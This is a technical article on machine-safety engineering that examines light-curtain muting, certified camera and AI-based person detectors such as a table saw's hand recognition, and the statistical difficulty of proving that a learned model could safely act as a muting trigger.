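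The interruption shows that something has entered the curtain, but not what. The 200 mm limit on the load's distance from the curtain stops people from entering ahead of the load only if the PLC times its signal correctly, and the PLC is the ordinary part of the system.

Leuze allows gating to end either when the load has passed and the beams are clear, or when the PLC withdraws its signal. With the first method, a person who follows the load so closely that the beams never clear could keep gating active, a problem that the muting rules in IEC 61496-1 guard against. With the second, the machine stops if the person is still in the beams when the PLC withdraws its signal.

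SICK's *Safe Entry Exit*, a product page, describes a similar system as an alternative to traditional muting, certified by the German testing organisation TÜV. The system combines a Type 4 protective device with a safety controller and takes its muting request from an ordinary PLC with a process sensor. SICK's *Safe Entry Exit* (2019), the operating instructions, shows that the safety controller makes more checks:

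- A second signal from the PLC must always be the opposite of the muting request.
- The load must interrupt the protective device within a set time after the request, four seconds at most.
- Muting has both a minimum and a maximum duration.
- When muting ends, the protective device must be clear, or the machine stops.

The opposite signals reveal a broken wire or an output stuck on, but not a wrong decision, because a PLC with a programming error sends a false request together with its correct opposite. The same would be true of any other source of the two signals, including a camera.

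The minimum duration can help distinguish a person from a load. The 1.2 m pallet in the earlier example blocks the beams for 6 s, while a person 300 mm deep walking through blocks them for about 0.2 s. However, the person is already inside by the time a duration check could reveal this, so protection depends heavily on the installation. SICK wants the lowest beam just above the pallet surface and requires a position that leaves no way past the material. If the lowest beam cannot run there, the risk assessment must consider people on an empty pallet.

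SICK also lets the PLC choose among up to four sets of time limits, for different conveyor speeds and lengths of material. The PLC cannot switch sets while muting is active, so it cannot extend a muting period that has already begun. As in protective-field switching, an ordinary signal selects from values configured in advance. If the PLC chooses the wrong set, a short load can still get the time limit meant for a long one.

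| Arrangement | If the ordinary signal is missing | If the ordinary signal is false |
|---|---|---|
| Muting enable | error and stop | muting sensors still have to show a valid load |
| Smart Process Gating | load trips the curtain | an interruption within 4 s counts as the load |
| Safe Entry Exit | load trips the curtain | an interruption in the set time counts as the load, subject to the checks on duration and ending |

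For the last two, safety depends on false requests and people rarely coinciding. Suppose the PLC sends one false request a week and people enter the opening by mistake ten times a year. If the two are unrelated, a mistaken entry falls within the four-second window after a false request about once in 15,000 years. But suppose one false request in a hundred is caused by somebody at the opening, for instance leaning past the process sensor to straighten a carton, who then reaches through the curtain. This would happen about once every two years. These figures are invented, and not every such entry would cause an injury. They show why a low rate of false signals is weak evidence of safety when the false signal and the person's presence have the same cause. The palletiser operator in Massachusetts died in a situation of this kind, because the pallet he straightened triggered the signal that started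 the hoist.

### What a performance level leaves out

The introduction to IEC 62046:2026 warns that a device's PL or SIL alone does not show that it is suitable. It also cites other factors that matter, such as an appropriate means of sensing, environmental conditions that affect detection, and how the device behaves when it has a fault.

Duplicate parts and regular checks deal well with electronic failures, such as a stuck output transistor or a dead receiver, and PFH measures the rate of dangerous failures that remain. Duplication and checks help much less with a failure to detect, in which every part works but the device still misses the person.

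Failures to detect can be far more frequent than electronic failures without changing the PFH. A sensor with a PFH of 10⁻⁷ might miss one person in 10,000 because their clothing reflects too little light. If ten people an hour approached the machine, the sensor would miss someone once every 1,000 hours on average, which is 10,000 times the rate of dangerous electronic failures. A second identical sensor would probably miss the same people.

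A separate IEC specification, IEC TS 62998-1, addresses this problem when the product standard for a sensor is missing or incomplete. It and a companion part cover matters that cannot be inferred from a failure rate. IEC TS 62998-1 gives special attention to systematic capabilities, meaning the ability to avoid errors that recur under the same conditions. The companion part, published in Germany as VDE's *DIN IEC/TS 62998-3* (2024), gives guidance on the use of algorithms and on how wavelength, the object's material and its surroundings affect detection.

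Missing an object is the dangerous failure for a protective sensor, but for a muting sensor the danger is in detecting the wrong one. A muting sensor that misses a load stops the line, while one that responds to a person sitting on the conveyor or a half-loaded pallet can switch off the light curtain. Better electronics would not prevent this, because the sensor is working correctly. Annex H can help a designer grade the sensors, but somebody still has to measure the gap beside the load.

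## Has a certified device ever decided by recognising what it sees?

Yes, but most certified devices that distinguish material from people use fixed rules rather than a trained model. Since at least 2009, SICK has offered a light curtain that recognises permitted patterns. The best-documented case of a trained model is a table saw that passed an independent examination in Germany in 2022. The saw lowers its blade when the model identifies a hand in a camera image, so the model triggers protection rather than relaxing it.

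### Light curtains that check a pattern

The C4000 Fusion is a safety light curtain that installers can mount flat, with its beams in a horizontal plane. According to SICK, the user sets how many objects may interrupt the beams, how wide and how far apart they may be, and in which direction and sequence they may pass. If the interrupted beams don't fit these settings, the machine stops. SICK's *C4000 Fusion* (2009), a product brochure, lists among its applications access protection without muting in car factories. The typical object there is a skid, the frame that carries a car body along the line.

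As an invented example, suppose the designer permits two objects, each 80 to 120 mm wide, with a gap of 500 to 600 mm between them. A person whose legs are 150 mm thick and 200 mm apart matches neither the width nor the gap, so the machine stops. It also stops if the person walks in next to the skid, because their legs add objects to the pattern or widen an existing one. A leg exactly in line with part of the skid goes undetected, because it blocks only beams that the skid already blocks. A skid with supports 150 mm wide and 300 mm apart would suit this method badly, because a person in mid-stride could produce the same pattern.

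Smart Box Detection, a function of SICK's deTec4 light curtain, accepts objects that look rectangular from the side, such as cardboard boxes and drums. The flat front of a box interrupts a block of beams almost simultaneously, and its top edge stays at the same height as it passes. An arm reaching in rarely produces either pattern. The beams above the box stay active, so somebody who reaches over it still stops the machine.

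They don't protect the space beside the box. If the beams run across the conveyor, a hand in that space and below the top of the box interrupts only beams that the box already blocks. The installer still has to keep the space small, as with muting. SICK recommends the function for machines that would otherwise need a tunnel guard, a fixed cover that lengthens the entrance to keep hands away from the hazard.

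Neither function is muting, because the detection of people continues throughout. The logic does look similar:

machine may run = curtain clear OR interrupted beams match a permitted pattern

With muting, separate sensors, often not safety-rated, supply the second condition. Here the safety-rated beams supply both, and a single interrupted beam outside the pattern stops the machine. According to SICK's data sheet *C4000 Fusion* (2025), the difference from conventional muting is that areas without an object stay protected. However, the curtain still gives permission by classifying what it detects, so it would wrongly give permission to a person who formed the permitted pattern.

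SICK's *C4000 Palletizer Std./Adv. C4000 Fusion* (2016) treats object monitoring as part of blanking, while its *deTec4* (2026) lists muting, Smart Box Detection, blanking and object pattern recognition separately. The comparison with blanking is reasonable because the user approves a shape in advance and no outside signal has to switch anything on. An engineer can also list every pattern the settings allow and check whether a person could produce one.

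### How IEC tests a camera that guards a machine

Cameras can protect people without recognising them. The technical specification IEC TS 61496-4-2 (2022) covers devices in which one camera, with its own light source, faces a fixed, regular background such as a black and white checkerboard. Anything that hides enough of the background switches the outputs to OFF. The device needs no information about the object's shape or surface, so a hand and a cardboard tube of the same size have the same effect.

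This makes testing manageable. The supplier provides opaque test pieces that represent parts of the body:

| Part of the body | Test piece |
|---|---|
| Finger, hand or wrist | cylinder up to 40 mm in diameter |
| Arm | cone widening from 40 to 55 mm over 180 mm, then a cylinder, 440 mm long in total |
| Leg | cone widening from 50 to 117 mm over 1,000 mm |
| Whole body | sphere up to 200 mm in diameter on a thin rod |

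The supplier has to consider at least three surfaces for the test pieces: a black one that reflects less than 5% of the device's light, a white one that reflects 80 to 90%, and a retroreflective one like the strips on safety vests. IEC also requires the supplier to consider camouflage, where an object resembles the background. The tester places the pieces near the background, near the camera and near the edges of the detection zone, and moves them at speeds up to 1.6 m/s.

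In the endurance test, a test piece stays for 96 hours in the position where it contrasts least with the background. This would expose a device whose automatic adjustments gradually lead it to treat a stationary object as background. Such a device could also stop detecting a person who has collapsed in front of a machine.

The device must work normally with 100 to 1,500 lux on the background. Outside that range it may stop the machine unnecessarily, but it must not fail to danger. If dirt on the lens means the camera cannot detect the specified objects at all, the outputs must go to OFF within the normal response time, or within five seconds if the dirt only weakens detection. If ageing parts reduce detection, the device must go into lock-out within five seconds.

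The fault tests combine broken parts with poor conditions. A fault in the image sensor might do no harm in good light but cause the device to miss an arm when contrast is low. IEC treats the fault and the low contrast together as a single fault, which the device must handle according to the Type 3 requirements. The tester also analyses the software filters and the criteria the device uses to decide that an object is present.

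The working group had doubts even about this comparatively simple technology. It recommended an independent review because so much depends on analysis and specialist test methods, and it considered the devices unsuitable for safety use unless the review could establish a high level of confidence.

A companion specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, covers stereo cameras, which calculate distance from two or more views. Pilz's SafetyEYE was an early 3D camera system for machine safety. According to Industrie-Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system*, it signals when objects enter user-defined spaces, needs at least 300 lux, and suits applications up to PL d and SIL 2. SICK's newer 3D camera, the safeVisionary2, is rated PL c, SIL 1 and Type 2. It measures distance by the travel time of light and has protective fields up to 4 m long. Sensory Robotics (2026) uses the same principle in its UL-certified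 SR-1, which slows a robot as a person approaches and stops it if "someone or something" gets too close. These systems can protect people well by reacting to an object's position, without needing to identify the object.

The same test methods would not work for a trained hand detector. A model that has learned what hands look like should ignore a grey cylinder, so the cylinder can't stand in for a hand. The tester would need many real hands, or convincing substitutes, in many positions and with different gloves and lighting.

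### Classifying people under stated conditions

IEC TS 61496-4-2, the camera specification, excludes "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected", as does IEC's laser-scanner standard of August 2025. The exclusion does not prohibit devices that classify objects this way. The camera specification refers designers to IEC TS 62998-1 for anything it doesn't cover.

The scope of IEC TS 62998-1, as published by BSI, the British standards body, explicitly includes distinguishing people from other objects. The specification's performance classes correspond to PL and SIL, but it avoids the device Types of IEC 61496 to prevent misuse. It also sets out tests for environmental influences indoors and outdoors.

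IEC is now turning this specification, which dates from 2019, into a full standard. The draft, listed in Slovenia as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), went to a vote that closed on 1 May 2026, and the Slovenian catalogue expects publication in September 2027. IEC warns that the text may change and that nobody should use it for reference yet. It does show how the committee wants to assess sensors that classify:

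- The manufacturer states the limits of use, and a failure to detect within those limits counts as a loss of detection capability. Classification can be one step of detection, so mistaking a person for a pallet would count as such a loss.
- A table sets minimum probabilities for correct decisions by sensors that have to respond often.
- Further limits apply to dangerous failures caused by the environment, such as weather or light. An annex calculates them from how often the sensor has to respond.
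- A sensor may report its confidence together with its decision, so the control system can react to an uncertain result.

Requirements like these cover what PFH does not, and they can be demanding. If ten people approach a machine each hour, keeping missed detections below one per million hours means missing fewer than one person in ten million.

The limits of use matter as much as the probability. A manufacturer could specify the sensor only for detecting upright adults in normal clothing, and it could then meet every requirement while missing a kneeling mechanic. The installer has to compare the stated limits with what people do at the machine. The draft also provides body measurements for children, which are seldom needed in a factory but are needed in a metro station.

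Neither the 2019 text nor the draft covers "proven in use", the argument that long operation without failures shows a component to be reliable, so a manufacturer who wants to rely on operating experience needs another basis for doing so.

### A saw that identifies hands

HAND GUARD is the German company Altendorf's safety system for sliding table saws, also called dimension saws. In 2019, the BGHM, the accident insurer for the German wood and metal trades, asked DGUV's research institute, IFA, to evaluate Altendorf's concept, according to IFA's information sheet *AI-based assistance system for dimension saws* (Seifen, 2024). According to the sheet's German version, software searches camera images for human hands, and when it identifies one in a dangerous position, the blade drops below the table within a fraction of a second.

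Here the AI makes the safety decision. No light curtain or other rated presence sensor has to confirm that a hand is present before the blade drops.

Altendorf (2022) dates the BGHM's certification to 9 May 2022. It consisted of an EC type examination, in which an approved body examines a machine design against European requirements, and the German GS mark for tested safety. Since no standard existed for a safety system with cameras and AI, the BGHM set three conditions of its own:

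1. The system must work at hand speeds of up to 2 m/s, typical of a slip or a reflex.
2. It must reach PL c, which already applied to sliding table saws.
3. It must detect hands with appropriate reliability, based on criteria for autonomous and AI systems.

The first condition leaves little time. At 2 m/s, a hand that enters the monitored area 200 mm from the blade reaches it in a tenth of a second. In that time the camera must record the hand, the software must identify it and the blade must disappear. Altendorf argues that cameras have an advantage over capacitive systems, which react only when a hand is very close to the blade.

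Performance levels have no equivalent of the third condition, and Altendorf gives no figure for it. An outside engineer therefore knows that the BGHM judged the detection reliable enough, but not how many hands the system may miss.

As a further check at start-up, the system must detect both of the operator's hands before the blade is allowed to start. This test finds a covered camera or a program that has stopped working, but it is too short to find rare errors. If the software missed one hand in a thousand at random, it would still pass 99.8% of these tests. A failure to recognise the hands during the test keeps the blade still, but a failure to recognise a hand once the blade is running leaves it running.

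Even then, a hand that the system misses is in roughly the same danger as at a saw without HAND GUARD, unless the operator has become less careful because of the system. A mistake by a learned muting trigger would be different because it would remove protection that the machine otherwise had. The saw is strong evidence that an official body will accept AI in a safety function at PL c, but it provides much weaker support for using AI to switch off a light curtain.

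The product has changed since 2022. According to Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026), every machine delivered with the system since August 2025 has a new generation of it, whose larger AI database reduces unintended activations. Users can also temporarily switch the safety function off for defined applications. If the software activates less often because it is less sensitive, it may also miss more hands. The announcement does not mention whether the BGHM examined the new version or how often each version misses a hand, so a buyer would need to ask which software version the certificate covers.

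Altendorf claimed in 2022 that the system could prevent almost all of the up to 120 reportable accidents a month in Germany. That would require nearly every saw to have the system, and the company cites no accident figures from workshops that use it.

### A camera that separates people from material

NeuraSafe, a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta, is closer to the learned trigger that a conveyor or robot cell would need. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced the sensor's certification to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the general standard for functional safety. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, prevent it from starting or warn the operator.

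The trade paper Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to TÜV without specifying which of the several separate German testing companies with that name issued it. In the robot cell it describes, the robot slows when a person enters the orange zone and stops when one enters the red zone. The AI distinguishes people from material, trolleys and other objects, so a trolley does not stop production. CPI Worldwide's profile of Invanta describes the company's system as a neural network that analyses live video.

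If NeuraSafe works as described, a trained model makes the safety decision here too, and its errors can be more dangerous than those of an ordinary presence sensor. A laser scanner stops the robot whether it detects a trolley or the person pushing it. A camera that ignores the trolley must still detect the person, even if the load hides most of their body. If it misses the person, it gives the robot false permission to continue at full speed.

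Neither the announcement nor the article explains what the certificate covers. The assessor might have examined the neural network's ability to detect people, or mainly the electronics, self-tests and outputs around it. A company could advertise a certified AI sensor in either case, but only the first kind of assessment supports relying on the model's classification. The certificate and its safety manual would show which was assessed, and the lighting, distances and postures for which the rating applies.

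SIL 1 also limits where the device can be used, because it corresponds roughly to PL c, while personnel detection on driverless trucks needs PL d and industrial robots have usually needed PL d too. An integrator has to establish what level the particular robot cell requires, and for a powerful robot SIL 1 will often be too low. *Technický týdeník*, which presents NeuraSafe as a replacement for fences around robots, therefore goes too far in concluding that the SIL 1 certificate makes such a workplace truly safe.

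### AI beside the rated function

Other products combine AI with safety-rated parts in ways that are easy to misread. LUIS Technology, a German maker of cameras for commercial vehicles, calls its SAFE EDGE AI the first AI camera with safety features. The company's *World innovation* lists a safety microcontroller, dirt detection and a check that the system is still running. The only rating it lists is ASIL-B, a grade from the automotive safety standard. That rating applies to communication, so a rated connection can still reliably deliver an incorrect output from the model.

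The camera warns the driver about people, but the driver currently decides whether to brake. LUIS Technology describes intervention in acceleration or braking as an aim for deeper integration. SICK's Visionary AI Assist has a similar purpose outdoors. Vollmuth, in *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*, says it detects people reliably and raises fewer false alarms, but this product description is not a PL or SIL rating.

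The ADAR ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair allows the opposite division of work. The *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) from exida, a functional safety certifier, gives it PL d in Category 2, SIL 2 capability and Type 3. The certified function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone and bring the machine to a safe state. It doesn't include identifying whether the object is a person. All About Industries reports that Sonair intends the sensor to complement cameras, including on humanoid robots. A robot could then use a trained model to plan its route while the rated sensor stops it for anything too close, regardless of the model's output.

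This list of products is not complete, and manufacturers of humanoid and warehouse robots may have certified learned detectors of their own. Recent research suggests that such certification is not yet routine. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) is a conceptual study of approving such a detector, with supervisors from the Swedish research institute RISE. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) regard AI as a promising solution where conventional safety measures restrict autonomous machines too much, but they consider it vital to demonstrate that those machines can operate safely alongside people.

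## How would a learned trigger differ from a muting sensor?

A muting sensor detects only that something is blocking its beam, whereas a learned trigger identifies the object and can get it wrong even when the camera, computer and wiring all work. On the pallet conveyor from the earlier example, a camera could film the opening, and a model could output "pallet, no person" whenever it detects a load with nobody near it. The control system would then mute the light curtain based on that output instead of the signals from M1 to M4.

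The two triggers compare as follows on the properties that matter for certification:

| Property | Muting sensors | Camera model |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | whether something blocks a beam | how closely the image resembles pallets and people in the training data |
| Known failure modes | a short list, such as a stuck output, dirt or a bent bracket | no complete list |
| Independence of channels | separate brackets, cables and operating principles | two models may make the same mistakes |
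| Self-test | every pallet switches each sensor on and off | a replayed image reveals a crashed program, but not an unfamiliar person |
| Response time | a few milliseconds | image capture plus calculation, and variable |
| Foreseeable misuse | someone imitates a load | someone hides, crouches or wears something the model handles badly |
| Stability after commissioning | changes with dirt and knocks | also changes with packaging, clothing, lighting and software updates |

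### What the beams cannot detect

Photoelectric muting sensors can't tell whether a person is with the pallet, so the light curtain is muted every time someone rides through on a pallet, walks in beside a half-empty one or crouches behind a tall load. A learned model that missed one rider in four would be far too unreliable to use as a safety scanner, but it would still detect three-quarters of the riders that the sensors always let through.

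The camera can also keep checking during the 8.5 s of muting and withdraw permission if somebody approaches. It could reject an empty pallet used to disable the curtain, a trick that Process Online's *Muting in practice* also describes. In Leuze's forklift example, it might detect the person who walks in during muting.

Learning could also reduce unnecessary stops and slowdowns. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, point out that laser scanners cannot tell people from other moving objects or one part of the body from another. In a robot cell, they used a depth camera and trained models to adjust the arm's speed to the nearest person or body part. This cut the cycle time of a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. The trial had few participants and repetitions, and Bricher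 and Müller do not present the system as certified or ready for use.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a learned monitor in a working factory. A neural network predicts whether anything occupies a stop zone around the robot or a slow-down zone that extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. The robot repeatedly stopped or slowed to 70% of its speed as workers came to load and unload material. The system is also a research prototype. Its reactions show that a learned monitor can work on a factory floor, though finding a rare miss would take a very long deployment.

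Cars provide the best evidence that an imperfect detector can prevent injuries. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a report from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers. The system can miss many people and still reduce crashes because the driver is still supposed to brake.

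Whether a model improves safety at the conveyor therefore depends on what else protects people there. When somebody stands beside a full pallet, ordinary muting sensors permit muting every time, but the load leaves no room to pass. A model that usually withheld permission in that case would be an improvement. The plant would create a danger if it then widened the opening, for instance to fit pallets of several sizes, and relied on the model to keep people out.

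### How often would it give false permission?

Suppose the plant has done that, so only the model prevents the curtain from being off while someone walks in beside the load. A pallet arrives every two minutes, which makes 30 requests for muting an hour, and a person is present at one of them. If the model gives false permission once in 1,000 such cases, the rate is

1 per hour × 1/1,000 = 10⁻³ per hour

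In continuous operation, that is almost nine false permissions a year. Not all of them would injure someone, since the person must also reach the moving parts. The rate is 1,000 times the upper limit of PL d, 10⁻⁶ per hour, but this compares only scale, because PFH does not measure recognition errors.

The result depends as much on how often people are there as on the model:

| A person is present at a request | False permissions per hour |
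|---|---|
| once an hour | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| once a day | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| once a week | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| once every six weeks | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

A fence that kept people away during all but one request in six weeks would improve safety as much as cutting the model's errors to a thousandth.

With a person present once an hour, the model must be wrong in fewer than one case in a million to stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. A manufacturer could try to demonstrate this by testing. If n independent trials all succeed, the error probability is below p with 95% confidence when

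(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or approximately n ≥ 3 / p

For p = 10⁻⁶, that means about three million trials without an error, or about 4.7 million if there is a single error. At one person an hour, three million trials would take 342 years of normal operation. If an actor walked up to the conveyor every 30 seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the trials would take 12.5 years. At that rate, showing that the model errs in fewer than one case in 1,000 would take little more than three days.

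Counting video frames as trials doesn't reduce the testing required, because many frames are nearly identical. A camera running at 30 frames per second records three million frames in 28 hours, but the 300 frames of a person standing beside the pallet for ten seconds amount to roughly one trial. The trials must also vary in the same ways as real use, since three million visits by one actor in one jacket would provide little evidence of how the trigger responds to a colleague in a raincoat.

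Developers sometimes calculate a system's reliability from single frames. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives requirements for a learned sign detector from a safety target for the whole system. The software confirms a sign after at least six detections in a series of frames, and the detector is allowed to miss about 18.7% of those frames. This tolerance comes from a binomial model, which treats each frame as a separate draw. If a detector missed a person in 10% of frames and the misses were independent, the probability of missing the person in six consecutive frames would be one in a million. But if the person is crouching behind a carton the whole time, whatever caused the first miss is still present in the next five frames, and the probability of missing all six may stay close to 10%.

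Butler and Finelli argue in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability of conventional life-critical software. The same statistical limit applies to a trained model, which also has no readable source code to inspect instead.

### What do person detectors miss?

Recent experiments report miss rates in percent rather than per million. None of the experiments described here used footage of a pallet conveyor, but several tested conditions that a camera there would be exposed to.

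In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) tested how posture affects the detection of people. They work at Gritt Robotics, whose robots move among crews on solar construction sites. They rendered 200 construction scenes several times, changing only the people. Their detector, a small network called YOLO11s, found 54.6% of 968 people when they stood upright. The detection rate fell by about 17 percentage points when the same figures were put in poses taken from site images, such as kneeling or bending.

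A crouching person takes up less of the image, which could explain the difference. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues selected 130 people who were not crowded or cut off by the edge of the picture, and matched the heights of standing and posed figures. The gap in this group fell from 29 points to 18 when they shrank the standing figures and to 25 when they enlarged the posed ones, so size explains only part of it.

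The absolute detection rates would be misleading for a conveyor. The detector was trained on only 200 real construction images and no rendered ones, and it found 87.5% of people in real validation images. The comparison between postures is more useful, as is the incidental finding that replacing one set of upright human figures with another also changed the detection rate by about 17 points. The choice of test figures can therefore matter as much as their posture, which is a serious problem for replacing the standard cylinders used to test safety cameras with standard dummies.

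Collecting more video may not solve the posture problem. Someone riding on a pallet would probably be sitting or crouching, but kneeling, squatting and deeply bent people made up 2.2% of the 3,762 examples that the company's automatic pipeline kept, and under 1% of those from the company's own cameras. Four separate checks suggested that the pipeline's quality filter discards such people more often than others, because it cannot estimate their joints with enough confidence.

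A camera above the conveyor would also view people from above. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a general-purpose detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one video filmed from a raised position and 26% in another. In a nearly vertical view it found 9%, although that figure comes from only six frames. A manufacturer would train a model on its own camera's view, and that model should do much better.

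The load can hide part of the person. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors for driving and found that hidden ankles, knees or hips raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average. Hidden upper-body joints raised it by 12.2 points, and hidden parts of the head by 4.7. The typical difficult case was a person behind something low and wide, such as a car, and a loaded pallet has much the same shape.

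Clothing and light can have unexpected effects. In the IIHS experiment, three cars from the 2023 model year drove towards a dummy at 25 mph in the dark (Carrier Management, 2025). The Honda hit it in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. When the dummy wore white, the Mazda slowed less as the researchers added light. IIHS did not establish the cause.

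AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a report on tests by the American motoring organisation, gives a more favourable trend. The share of night-time collisions that such braking systems avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Before these tests, a designer listing the faults of a car's braking system would probably have counted reflective strips as a help. The manufacturer of a muting sensor, by contrast, can list the ways the sensor fails and say which of them keep muting on.

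The model must also recognise the pallet. *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) reports that its detector sometimes misidentified dark shelves and rectangular shadows as pallet holes, and was less reliable in poor light or when pallets were partly hidden. If the conveyor model misidentified a shadow as a pallet, it would mute the curtain with no load in the opening.

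### Would a vision-language model judge better?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and outputs a text answer. Someone could use it to check whether anyone is on the pallet, beside it or about to climb on, without first training it on each situation. It might also detect that a pallet is only half loaded, which no muting sensor can do.

Tests of hazard judgement have so far produced poor results:

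- In *iSafetyBench* (2025), most of eight models scored between 35% and 50% on questions about industrial video. They did 6.7 percentage points worse on hazards than on normal actions.
- *TSHA* (2026) tested 22 models on 1,707 questions about indoor hazards and found that they lacked robust judgement. Training on its data raised scores by up to 18.3 points.
- In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026), scores varied by type of laboratory, and one model scored zero when it had only images to go on. The evaluation also counted answers in an invalid format, which a control system would have to treat as no permission.
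- *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios* (2026) traces most false alarms to harsh light, reflections, shadows and similar conditions, and omissions often to small or partly hidden objects. A model that misidentified the scene tended to get the rest wrong too.

These questions are harder than "Is there a person?", and newer models may do considerably better. For muting, how the models fail matters more than their scores. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examined false alarms about workers being struck on construction sites. As the title indicates, the models relied on which things usually appear together, even when their positions in the image contradicted it. This produces false alarms on building sites because workers and machinery often appear together in dangerous situations there. The same tendency could make a model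 miss a person on a conveyor, where almost every picture shows a pallet with nobody on it. This is an inference from another setting, but it can be tested by putting people on pallets.

The wording of the request can also affect detection. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) used detectors that search for whatever objects the user names. One often missed the load hanging from a crane or labelled the crane as the load. The other was steadiest when the user's list also included machines it might confuse with the load, such as excavators and trucks. The list is therefore part of the safety configuration, and adding a word to it would call for a new test.

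### Self-tests, delays and later changes

Every pallet tests M1 and M2, but testing the model's most important output the same way would require a person at every pallet. Replaying stored pictures of people between loads would reveal a crashed program or a damaged model file, but not how the model responds to a person unlike those in the pictures. The table saw that must detect both of the operator's hands before starting has the same limitation.

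Checking that the camera image reaches the model intact would not help much either. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of two families of vision-language models to find out why they gave wrong answers about objects' colour, material or shape. They estimate that the model had encoded the necessary visual evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. In most of these errors, therefore, the image was good enough and correctly encoded, so a test of the optics or electronics would have passed.

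A model also takes time to produce a result. Suppose it needs 0.25 s for each image and starts the next one only when it has finished. Someone who comes into view just after it captures an image will not affect the output for almost 0.5 s, and can walk 0.8 m in that time. The pallet moves only 0.1 m, so the delay matters much more for detecting people than for detecting loads.

Bricher and Müller measured this delay by having the robot's controller flash a light bulb and timing how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera took a picture, because the system then had to do most of the processing twice. They measured each algorithm for 300 s, which cannot establish the worst case that a safety calculation needs, including hardware faults and irregular communication. Better accuracy can also lengthen the delay. In *People Counting Using YOLO-Based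 Detection and Clustering for a Mobile Robot*, the most accurate detector took twice as long per image as the YOLO models it was compared with.

Misuse is also harder to predict with a model. To fool the beams, a person has to imitate an object over a metre long, so the installer can work out roughly how someone might do it, but nobody can list in advance everything that would make a model output "no person". Operators may find out by accident, for example when the line restarts while they are bending over behind a stack of boxes. But a camera that stopped the line less often would give them less reason to look for ways to fool it.

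An installer can recheck the spacing of muting sensors with a tape measure after ten years. A learned model's file doesn't change by itself either, but its error rate may change without a fault message when a customer orders black shrink-wrap, the plant replaces its lamps, or workers start wearing winter jackets. Software updates are a more obvious problem, because a new version may fail to detect people whom the old one detected. Three million successful trials apply only to the version that the manufacturer tested.

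### Do two models make two signals?

Muting requires at least two independent signals, so a designer might install two models and mute the curtain only when both output "pallet, no person". If each model wrongly permitted muting once in 1,000 cases, both would do so together only once in a million, but only if their errors were unrelated.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 programs from one specification. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran each one on a million random cases.

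The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 of the cases. At the programs' measured failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. One program from Virginia failed in 323 cases, and one from California failed in all of those cases too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

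The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the task. Several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared mistakes resulted from an unclear specification.

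The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. It showed only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method objected to the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating what it had done.

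Object detectors show the same pattern. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five different detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They measured the average share of objects that all the models in a group got wrong, counting false alarms as well as misses. The last column shows the share expected if every model were wrong as often as the first and the errors were independent.

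| Number of models | All wrong, measured | All wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.03% |

Adding a second model halved the errors, but each further model helped less. Models with similar designs shared more errors. Two versions of the YOLO detector were both wrong on about 15% of objects, compared with 7% for the best pair of different designs. Adding cameras helped less than adding models. Five cameras, mounted up to 0.6 m either side of the centre and all feeding the same model, left 9.7% of errors, about as many as two different models with one camera.

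Requiring agreement would also stop the conveyor line for many of the objects on which the models disagree. The share of objects that at least one model got wrong rose from 19.4% with one model to 27.5% with two.

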